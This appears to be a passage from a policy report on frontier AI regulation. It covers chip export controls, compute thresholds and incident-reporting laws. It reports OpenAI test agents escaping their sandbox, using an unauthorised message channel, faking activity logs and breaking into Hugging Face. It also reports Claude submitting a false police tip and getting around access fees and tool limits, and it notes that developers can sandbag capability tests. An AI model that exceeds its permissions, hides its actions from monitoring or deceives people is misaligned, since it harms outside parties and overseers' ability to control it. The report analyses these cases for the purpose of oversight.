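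OpenAI took about a week to discover the breach. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected. A security alert on 19 July started the investigation that traced the intrusion to OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI publicly took responsibility two days later.

Whether this was reckless depends on who knew what. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one team at the company had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, and had also seen agents exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel. But the leaders who dealt with a related security failure on 5 July did not know about the channel or grasp its significance, and the hacking tests resumed. OpenAI also had software for monitoring its models' written reasoning but had not applied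 it to these tests. It estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

This is probably best described as serious negligence. The company had the warning, but it had not reached the people who could have stopped the tests. A reporting duty would make it harder to use that ignorance as an excuse, because somebody would have to collect such warnings and answer for them. A company that continued testing after that would plainly be reckless.

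OpenAI quarantined the prototype's weights and paused part of the training of models intended for release. Its largest planned run of that type was still on hold on 26 August. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* that, two days after OpenAI's admission, a "kill switch" bill appeared in the House of Representatives that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The outside investigators examined only the events of 7 to 13 July, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of the missed warnings in May.

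METR has documented dozens of similar incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and Anthropic disclosed in October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. During a 2026 cyber test run by AISI, a government body, agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. A government that wants to review dangerous models therefore has to contain them as securely as it expects companies to.

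### Chip export controls

An export control makes it illegal to send certain goods abroad without a licence. If a country cannot buy advanced chips freely, its next frontier model will be slower and more expensive to train, but the control does nothing about models that already exist.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has expanded its controls on advanced chips unevenly since October 2022. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have introduced worldwide licensing for chips and controls on some model weights. In May, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, which left companies unsure which requirements still applied. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese companies may have used the opening to buy advanced chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

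In January 2026, according to Baker McKenzie, BIS began reviewing some exports to China case by case, including Nvidia's H200 chip, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. In May, however, BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance that companies headquartered in China still needed licences for their operations in other countries.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers renting access to chips. Previously, a Chinese company could use American chips in another country's data centre without importing any. BIS (2026) wants to stop companies from using such arrangements to get round the limits on shipping chips. BIS administers the rule but disclosed that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it.

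Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers.

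"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For 16-bit operations, the limit is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. A cluster of that size would need more than four years at full speed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so the rule also covers computing well below the scale of frontier training.

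The measure is interim mainly in a procedural sense. An "interim final rule" binds companies immediately, while the public can still comment on it, in this case until 19 January 2027. Officials may revise it afterwards, but the label does not commit them to ending the controls, which have already lasted four years.

It is hard to tell how much the controls have achieved. Chinese models still trail American ones on cyber tests, as the controls' supporters would expect, but differences in talent or money could also explain this. The lead over open-weight models shrank while the controls were in force, although enforcement was patchy at times. The November rule also removes the export category for model weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had created, even though Washington has tightened its controls on chips.

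### Are the dangers overstated, or already illegal?

A sceptic can accept this evidence and still find it unimpressive, because beginners with AI did no better at the core laboratory tasks and the simulated networks had no defenders. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack failed, and that the agents only simulated the destructive commands they issued to cloud systems. Hugging Face also stopped the attack itself, with the help of its own AI tools.

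Restrictions on AI can hurt defenders as well. When Hugging Face's staff asked Anthropic's models to analyse the attack, the models refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff turned to GLM-5.2, whose open weights they could run on their own machines. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The company did not oppose safeguards on hosted models, but its experience shows that a ban on open weights would harm security.

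The legal objection is that governments already have the tools they need. Making a biological weapon and breaking into a computer are crimes, whether or not the culprit uses AI. A company harmed by another's carelessness can sue. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, as any other hacking victim might.

These objections are strongest against sweeping restrictions. The biological trial gives little support to the claim that chatbots already let beginners make viruses. But relying on the limits of particular models is risky when abilities are growing so quickly. In September 2026, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. The damage at Hugging Face was minor, but that is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI's monitoring had failed and the company could not have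 counted on the agents' restraint.

Existing law deals better with weaponisation than with reckless development. Hacking laws generally require that a person meant to gain access, and nobody at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers. A negligence claim could cover a breach of that size, but it would deter a company less if the possible harm far exceeded what the company could pay, and would do little against an anonymous attacker or a developer abroad. Lawsuits also usually begin after the damage, so they would not have alerted the people who could have stopped the tests in July to the warning signs of late May.

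## Deciding which models and companies are covered

Legislators can define which models and companies a rule covers by the compute used to develop a model, by what the model can do in tests, by the size of the company, or by letting officials designate models case by case. They can also combine these methods, since one may cover a developer that another misses.

### Training compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) consider training compute the most suitable measure now available for identifying general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny. Compute tends to rise with capability and risk, and developers can measure it but cannot easily get around it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts compute mainly as a first filter, after which officials should look at the model itself.

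Training an ordinary language model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is just below 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk". With 17 trillion tokens, the model would be just above the threshold. A developer can stay below it by stopping training a little early, and would lose very little capability.

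Compute thresholds also miss unusually efficient models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. Both were near the frontier in 2025 but below the European threshold and far below the 10²⁶ in President Biden's Executive Order 14110. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the 10²⁶ figure arbitrary and argues that small models with small datasets can also set the frontier. One of its examples, an open vision model called LWM, took about 5.6 × 10²² FLOP.

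### Measured capability

A capability threshold covers models based on the dangerous things they can do. If a model can guide a beginner through making a virus, it falls under the rule whether it took 10²³ or 10²⁷ FLOP to train. However, nobody can test a model until it exists, and by then someone may have stolen it. Officials also need a test for every danger they care about, and tests become less useful as models improve. AISI's longest hacking exercises, for example, became too easy to show the limits of the strongest models.

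Thorough testing takes a lot of resources, so it makes sense to do it in two steps. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers that are still behind the frontier, starts with checks that take few resources. It moves to intensive evaluation only when a model no longer meets the conditions for being treated as safely behind the frontier.

A developer can keep a model below a capability threshold by testing it poorly, because models score lower with few attempts or no tools. A developer can also train the model to refuse dangerous questions, which lowers its score even though the knowledge remains and anyone with the weights can often recover it. Government testers can reduce this problem by running the tests themselves with the safeguards removed.

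IFP, an American think tank, proposes thresholds for using AI to automate AI research. The government would specify which automated research activities could pose severe risks and how much of each is too much. Above those thresholds, it would give companies incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as new applications.

### Company size and official designation

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), another American think tank, proposes regulating companies instead of individual models. A company could be covered once its total yearly spending on AI research, or its total compute, passes a threshold. The rule would then apply to everything the company does, including how it protects its algorithms and whether an insider could sabotage its safety systems. It would also cover models the company never releases, such as the OpenAI prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

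A spending rule misses a small group that downloads a powerful model and spends little to make it more dangerous. A larger developer could try to stay below the spending threshold by dividing its work among subsidiaries or by recording research spending as another kind of expense. The rule therefore needs to add up the spending of companies under common control.

Some proposals cover a model only if both it and its developer are large. According to *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, Anthropic's proposed framework covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP if the developer earns more than $500 million a year. The revenue threshold exempts start-ups, but it also exempts a laboratory that is funded by investors and earns little, however large its models are. A threshold based on spending would cover that laboratory.

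Designation gives officials discretion to deal with surprises. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of models above that threshold. A company with a model above the threshold can argue that it shouldn't be covered. But officials can only designate models they know about, so a developer can avoid designation by publishing little and using its best model internally. Designation also invites lobbying, and a company may reasonably suspect favouritism if a rival isn't designated. It works best as a supplement to a numerical rule, with published criteria and a right of appeal.

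### Gladstone's example tiers

The Gladstone plan illustrated its future licensing system with tiers starting at 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The table compares these thresholds with other proposals and with real models.

| Training compute | Rules that start here | Models between this level and the next |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Monitoring and approval, in the agreement of Scher and colleagues | LWM |
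| 10²³ FLOP | Gladstone's second tier | |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Gladstone's third tier; prohibition, in the agreement of Scher and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120B |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Gladstone's fourth tier; the EU's presumption of systemic risk; ControlAI's training licence | GPT-4 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Reporting under Executive Order 14110 | |

In the third tier, developers would have had to protect a model's weights, on the grounds that a leak would be irreversible and might damage national security. The plan treated models in the fourth tier as too dangerous to develop for the time being. A published estimate of about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which was already on sale, put it in that tier, and critics concluded that the plan would have barred existing products. Some liked the tiered structure but thought a ban could not realistically begin below 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the plan's threshold.

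Edouard Harris, the plan's lead author, replied that the numbers were "solely examples" to show how to calculate a consistent set of thresholds, a warning repeated in several places in the plan. He added that the plan gave the regulator broad freedom to set its own thresholds because any fixed number could soon be out of date.

Harris is right about the text, since the executive summary also describes the scheme as an example and expects regulators to choose and update their thresholds. But the critics had a point, because readers remember a number better than the caveat beside it. The plan also did recommend the method that the numbers illustrated, and a regulator that applied it in 2024 with the same 18-month target and assumptions would have arrived at much the same tiers. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the target makes sense.

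### Working out a breakout time

A regulator converts its desired breakout time into a limit on computing power by taking the compute needed to train the best existing system from scratch and dividing it by that breakout time.

For GPT-4, the training compute is about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Eighteen months is about 4.73 × 10⁷ seconds. The ceiling is therefore

2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ 4.73 × 10⁷ ≈ 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

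An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ sixteen-bit operations per second. Training typically uses only part of that speed. At 40% use, each chip contributes about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so it takes roughly 1,100 chips to reach the ceiling. That is about one and a half times the computing power at which the American export rule of November 2026 begins to apply to data centres serving Chinese companies.

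The calculation assumes that the developer's algorithms are no more efficient than OpenAI's were, but Harris and colleagues wanted the delay to hold under worst-case assumptions. If a rogue developer had algorithms three times as efficient, the ceiling would fall to about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or about 370 chips.

This is close to ControlAI's threshold of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, above which a data centre would need a licence. A data centre running at that speed would take about six and a half years to train GPT-4 and just over three years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. If ControlAI means peak speed, about a hundred H100s would be enough to require a licence, and at 40% use they would take more than sixteen years to train GPT-4.

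Frontier training now takes place on a much larger scale. Developers seldom publish the compute used for their newest models, but *AI Sovereignty* (2026) reports that data centres drawing one to five gigawatts could support runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. These figures describe capacity and don't show that anyone has trained such a model. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP in a hundred days would require about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or about 2,600 times the GPT-4 ceiling. Even a run of 10²⁶ FLOP over the same period would require 26 times the ceiling. Applying the ceiling to everyone would therefore stop all frontier training. If companies could exceed it with a licence, those with licences could continue, and it would be hard for anyone else to catch up unnoticed.

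The ceiling on computing capacity depends heavily on which model the regulator wants to delay. If the best model had taken 10²⁸ FLOP to train, an 18-month delay would put the ceiling at about 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or more than half a million H100s. A developer just under that ceiling could train GPT-4 in a little over a day. A regulator that always bases the ceiling on the newest model will keep raising it, even if older models are dangerous enough to worry about.

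The words "from scratch" are a more serious problem. In 2024 it was fair to assume that most rogue developers would start from scratch, but anyone can now download a strong open-weight model and build on it. *AI breakout time*, a proposal from September 2026, measures how long it would take to get from the best systems a pause would permit to gravely dangerous ones, which could fully automate AI research or enable attacks with biological weapons.

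The proposal borrows its approach from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, it would aim for two to three years because progress is harder to predict. If the estimate of the time remaining is three times too high, a three-year target still leaves a year to react, while a one-year target leaves only four months. AI also helps build its successors, so progress may speed up toward the end.

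By this standard, some existing models are already too advanced. The proposal favours destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest models, which hardly any government would contemplate as a first step. Applying the standard also requires knowing how far today's models are from the danger, and the proposal's figure of one to two years for automated research is a personal guess. The GPT-4 calculation has firmer inputs but addresses a less important question. A regulator could reasonably use it to set the scope of a reporting duty, but it is too weak a basis for deciding which models to destroy.

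### How thresholds age

If algorithmic efficiency triples annually, the slowest rate in Barnett's range, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take only 10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years. It would then fall below the 10²⁶ threshold, although it would be just as dangerous.

With a tenfold gain each year, the compute needed would drop to 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. A sixtyfold gain, the fastest in the range, would bring it down to about 2.8 × 10²², below the lowest of Gladstone's three thresholds. With estimates this far apart, nobody can set a schedule of reductions in advance with much confidence.

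*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites growth of four to five times a year in the largest training runs over the past decade. Based on that trend, it forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶. A rule written for a handful of companies could eventually apply to many ordinary products.

These two trends call for opposite changes to the threshold. A regulator that wants to concentrate on the newest models should raise it, as Belfield expected. A duty to warn the government about unfamiliar abilities, for example, can apply to only the most advanced models. A regulator that wants to keep a particular dangerous ability under supervision should lower the threshold. For example, a rule against models that help make biological weapons has to cover smaller models as the cost of developing that ability falls.

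"Effective compute" is meant to address the second case. It multiplies the actual operations by the gain in efficiency since a chosen year, so that 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the example above still counts as 10²⁶. Inspectors can count chips and hours, but they have to estimate efficiency, and a company near the threshold would have a strong reason to dispute the estimate.

### Reinforcement learning and compute spent on answers

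A compute threshold also needs rules for which training compute counts. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. Suppose the model of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP then makes a billion attempts of 10,000 tokens each. Generating those 10¹³ tokens takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training on them takes about six, or another 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This brings the total to 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the model exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold only if the rules count reinforcement learning.

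Distillation can also produce a capable model that falls below a compute threshold. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model acquires some of the large one's ability with less training compute. Aguirre (2025) proposes counting rules for distilled and fine-tuned models, where fine-tuning means further training of a finished model. A rule that adds the original model's compute to the new one's would stop developers from avoiding the threshold this way, but it would also cover a student who slightly adjusts a large open-weight model. Requiring a minimum amount of extra compute would exempt the student, but it would also exempt changes that take little compute, such as removing safeguards.

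A count of operations also depends on the number format. Modern AI chips can perform about twice as many eight-bit operations per second as sixteen-bit ones, so the raw count can double without any increase in chips or time. Regulators need to set a conversion between formats, as the American export rules do when they multiply a chip's speed by the number of bits.

Training thresholds don't count the compute that a model uses when it answers. A company can get better results from the same weights by letting the model reason for longer or by running many copies together. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. Aguirre would therefore set separate limits on the compute for training a model and the compute for running it. An easier interim measure would be to test models with generous amounts of time and many copies, and to require a new test when a company greatly increases either.

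### Rolling thresholds and who may revise them

A rolling threshold changes on a schedule or according to a formula. The simplest kind follows the size of the largest training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run would apply to a stable 14 to 16 models, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 35. Officials would need to know the size of that run, which companies often keep secret. A single very large run could also remove other models from coverage immediately. If the record rose from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would no longer be covered, even though its risks had not changed.

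*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* puts all frontier companies on one calendar:

1. Companies register their plans, with predictions of how the model will behave and conditions for halting the run.
2. On 1 January, the regulator raises the maximum size of a training run.
3. The regulator treats all models submitted by 30 June as if they had arrived together, and evaluates them over the next six months.
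4. On 31 December, it approves the models that passed. If none did, it postpones the next increase.

A company would gain nothing by finishing in February instead of June, which should reduce the temptation to skip safety work. Researchers would also have a year to study each generation before a larger one went on sale. Models two or three generations old would need no oversight, so a hostile regulator could delay a company but not shut it out forever.

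That exemption is the weak point. Suppose the maximum size and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year. After two years, an unsupervised developer at the original size would have nine times the original effective compute. The largest models approved the year before would have had the same amount, with three times the size and three times the efficiency. The exempt developer would therefore be only one year behind the approved frontier. The author acknowledges that the plan doesn't address risks from models far below the frontier.

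*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests a better signal for lowering a compute threshold. Officials would lower it when a model matches an earlier level of performance with less compute. They would still use compute to decide which training runs need scrutiny in advance, and would use tests on finished models to keep the threshold in roughly the right place.

Someone needs the authority to update the thresholds. LawAI, a legal research group, told a Californian working group that updating is perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, because a law that isn't updated will by default stop fitting the systems it was meant for. A legislature is the most legitimate body to revise a threshold but usually the slowest. ControlAI would give the task to an expert AI Security Board, advised by scientists, industry and the security agencies. The agreement that Scher and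 colleagues drafted would let the governments involved change the limits after it took effect. It would also ban some algorithmic research, to slow the advances that make the limits less effective.

If a legislature lets a board set the threshold, companies will press the board to raise it, and an ambitious board may lower it until it supervises much of the industry. The legislature can limit both risks by stating the threshold's purpose, setting an upper and a lower bound, and requiring a public review every six or twelve months. The board could then change the threshold quickly within those bounds but would need new legislation to go beyond them. It should also be able to lower the threshold at short notice, since a published algorithm may spread within days.

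### Thresholds kept secret

Officials have good reasons to keep parts of a capability test secret. A detailed test of whether a model can help make nerve agents could show an attacker which steps matter, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* allows for the regulator to use partly secret tests.

Hiding the rule that decides who must take the test is much harder to justify. A company that doesn't know the rule can't tell whether it is breaking the law, and may either submit every model or risk submitting none. Its rivals can't tell whether officials are treating them equally. Secrecy also lets officials change the rule for a company they dislike, with little risk that a court or legislature will notice.

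Officials could publish the trigger for submitting a model, such as a compute or spending figure, and keep only the dangerous test material confidential. The company would receive its result with reasons, and a judge or inspector with security clearance could examine the confidential material. The rolling-threshold plan would also give outsiders, including competitors, limited access to a model so they could try to demonstrate unsafe behaviour that the official tests had missed. They could do this without seeing the test questions.

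## Reporting duties

Reporting duties are the lightest of the binding measures, because a company has to give officials information on time but can still train and release whatever it likes.

Legislators writing a reporting duty must decide who reports, what triggers a report, how soon it is due, which body receives it, who else may read it, and what happens to a company that fails to report. A weak decision on one point can make the others ineffective, as when a report is due within 24 hours but almost nothing triggers one.

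Some reporting duties cover a company's plans, such as a training run or a new computing cluster. The company knows its own plans and can report them before any harm occurs. Other duties cover incidents, which the company may not have noticed. Officials can use reports of plans to decide which developers to watch, and reports of incidents to warn other developers whose systems may have the same fault.

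Both kinds of reporting duty suit an interim stage because they give officials evidence for writing later rules. Ziosi (2026) defends California's frontier AI law on these grounds in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment.

### Training runs under Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023 and gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), a copy of the order in a database of AI laws, lists what companies had to disclose. Anyone developing a powerful general-purpose model, or intending to, had to describe:

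- training under way or planned, and how the company protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to misuse a model or make it fail

Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

Until the Commerce Department set its own thresholds, the reporting duty applied from 10²⁶ training operations for most models and from 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, presumably because a specialised biological model can become dangerous with far less compute. Computing clusters had to be reported if their theoretical peak reached 10²⁰ operations per second. At the 40% utilisation typical of training, such a cluster would take about a month to reach 10²⁶ operations, so officials would probably have known about it before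 anyone could finish a run of that size.

The order also directed the department to propose a rule requiring cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. This is a good way to learn about a training run that the developer would rather hide, because the cloud company reports it.

The administration required developers to report under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and collect information from companies, so it needed no new statute. Critics thought it a stretch to use a law about wartime production to supervise software. The order's defenders could answer that it only required companies to provide information, which the Act plainly allows the government to collect. Under the Act, anyone who wilfully refused could be fined up to $10,000 or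 imprisoned for up to a year.

The reporting duty rested on a presidential order, so it depended on the next president's support, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule four months earlier to make the reports quarterly, but never finalized it. There is no public record that the reports companies did make changed any government decision.

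### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which closes one of the gaps in simpler compute thresholds. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

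These large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses. They are closer to reports of plans than of incidents, and they cover the period before release, which many rules do not.

Every frontier developer, large or small, must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

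1. Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
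4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke the deception.

Three of the four categories of reportable incident under SB 53 require actual harm. Late amendments, in September 2025, narrowed some of them to incidents that hurt someone. As a result, if a thief copied the weights of even the most capable model, the developer would have no duty under SB 53 to report the theft until someone was injured.

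The same drafting weakens the law's shortest deadline. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But this duty applies only to critical safety incidents, so in most cases someone must already have been harmed before the developer has to give an urgent warning.

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 was the law's first real test. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons: nobody died or was injured, and the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

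The second reason is debatable, because the exclusion covers a test designed to elicit deception and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs, which looks very much like deceiving the developer to defeat its monitoring. OpenAI could still reply that the episode did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A duty will produce few reports if it leaves that judgement to the company with the most to lose from reporting.

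State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that the stricter bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have covered the attack. The emergency office defended the narrower scope, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable as a general principle, but in this case a developer's own agents had broken into another company. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In November the state's advisers recommended wider incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

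Only the Attorney General can sue over a missing report, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, cut from $10 million during drafting. The current maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

The law's results are hard to judge because incident reports are exempt from public records requests. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, thought it was unclear whether any company was complying. The emergency office must produce yearly summaries of incidents, with names removed, starting in January 2027.

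### New York and the European Union

Ziosi notes that SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists incident reporting among the subjects all three states now cover. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The shorter deadline is an improvement, but the final text borrows heavily from California's, so it is likely to exclude much the same incidents.

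Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model's training compute reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of it becoming clear that it will. The developer must then report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". These are incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

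The AI Act's phrase "without undue delay" is vague, so the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets specific deadlines. Companies sign the code voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must make a first report within two days if their model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious harm. They must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must report even if they have only a reasonable suspicion that their model was involved, so they can't put off the first report until they have finished investigating.

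The European duty is wider than California's because it can cover property damage or a breach even when nobody is hurt. It is weaker before release because the Act generally exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market. It is therefore doubtful that the Act covered OpenAI's unreleased prototype.

The AI Office can now enforce the duty, but companies send it their incident reports in confidence, so outsiders cannot count them.

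### One incident under six rules

Suppose a developer discovers that an agent it was testing has filled in forms on several outside websites and used a software flaw to run commands on one of the servers. Nobody is hurt, no model weights have left the company, and the agent did not try to hide anything from its developer. The table shows the developer's reporting deadlines under each rule, including the 72-hour and 30-day deadlines in Senators Schatz and Warner's Safety Board bill.

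| Rule | Time allowed | Would this incident count? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | None set for incidents | No | Revoked |
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Probably not, as nobody is hurt or deceived | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 72 hours | Probably not, for similar reasons | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Only if the harm is serious | In force |
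| EU code of practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach (5 days) | Voluntary |
| Schatz and Warner's bill | 72 hours and 30 days | Depends on the final text | Not law |

The developer probably would not have to report the incident under any American rule in force. Small changes to the facts would matter more than a different deadline. If the server had run a hospital's equipment and a patient had been injured, the developer would have a strong reason to report in California and might have only two days to report in Europe.

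### The false tip in Philadelphia

A similar real case occurred on 18 July 2026, when Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send information to the Philadelphia police. Claude filled in the site's form as though it were a person who might know something about an unsolved killing, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes.

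The fake murder tip that an Anthropic AI model sent to Philadelphia police was recorded as spam and never reached the department's crime centre. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, shut down the testing process and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

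Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It sorts the actions into four groups: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, bypassing a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House, and judged that the cases had minimal real-world effect.

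A deadline alone would have done little to reduce the delay. The police learned of the tip after 81 days. Anthropic did not know about it for the first 72, so a deadline that runs from discovery would not have shortened that period. Anthropic then took nine days to tell the police. That would have met California's 15-day deadline, which would have expired on 13 October, but missed New York's 72-hour deadline, which would have expired on 1 October.

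Neither standard applied to the tip, because nobody was hurt and Claude deceived the police rather than its developer. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also one of Anthropic's smaller models and may fall below California's 10²⁶ threshold. Even if SB 53 had applied, Anthropic would have had to inform the state of California, not the police in Philadelphia. Data breach laws commonly require a company to tell the people affected, and a similar duty would have addressed the police's complaint much better.

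Anthropic's disclosure was therefore largely voluntary. Officials in Washington have since shown impatience with voluntary disclosure. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, which plans its own reporting system, warned companies in October that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

### Incidents that nobody has noticed

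Companies can only report what they detect, and Anthropic's other searches show how hard detection can be. After the Hugging Face attack, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found three cases of Claude getting into other organisations' systems and disclosed them on 30 July. But the search had missed a batch of transcripts. In August, staff noticed the gap while collecting material to share with the evaluators at METR, and found a fourth case from January.

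Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four cases and no others that were as severe. This was a serious effort, although it relied on Anthropic's own model to judge the conduct of its models.

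The fourth case went unnoticed for about seven months and was found partly because an outside organisation was about to look at the records. This is a good reason to combine a duty to report incidents with a duty to look for them. Legislators could require developers to keep logs of what their agents do outside the company, search those logs at fixed intervals and tell officials how long each incident went undetected.

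California law requires the state's reporting form to include the date of the incident, but not the date the company discovered it. Without the discovery date, officials can't tell whether the company met the 15-day deadline or how well its monitoring works. The state's emergency office could already add that date to the form.

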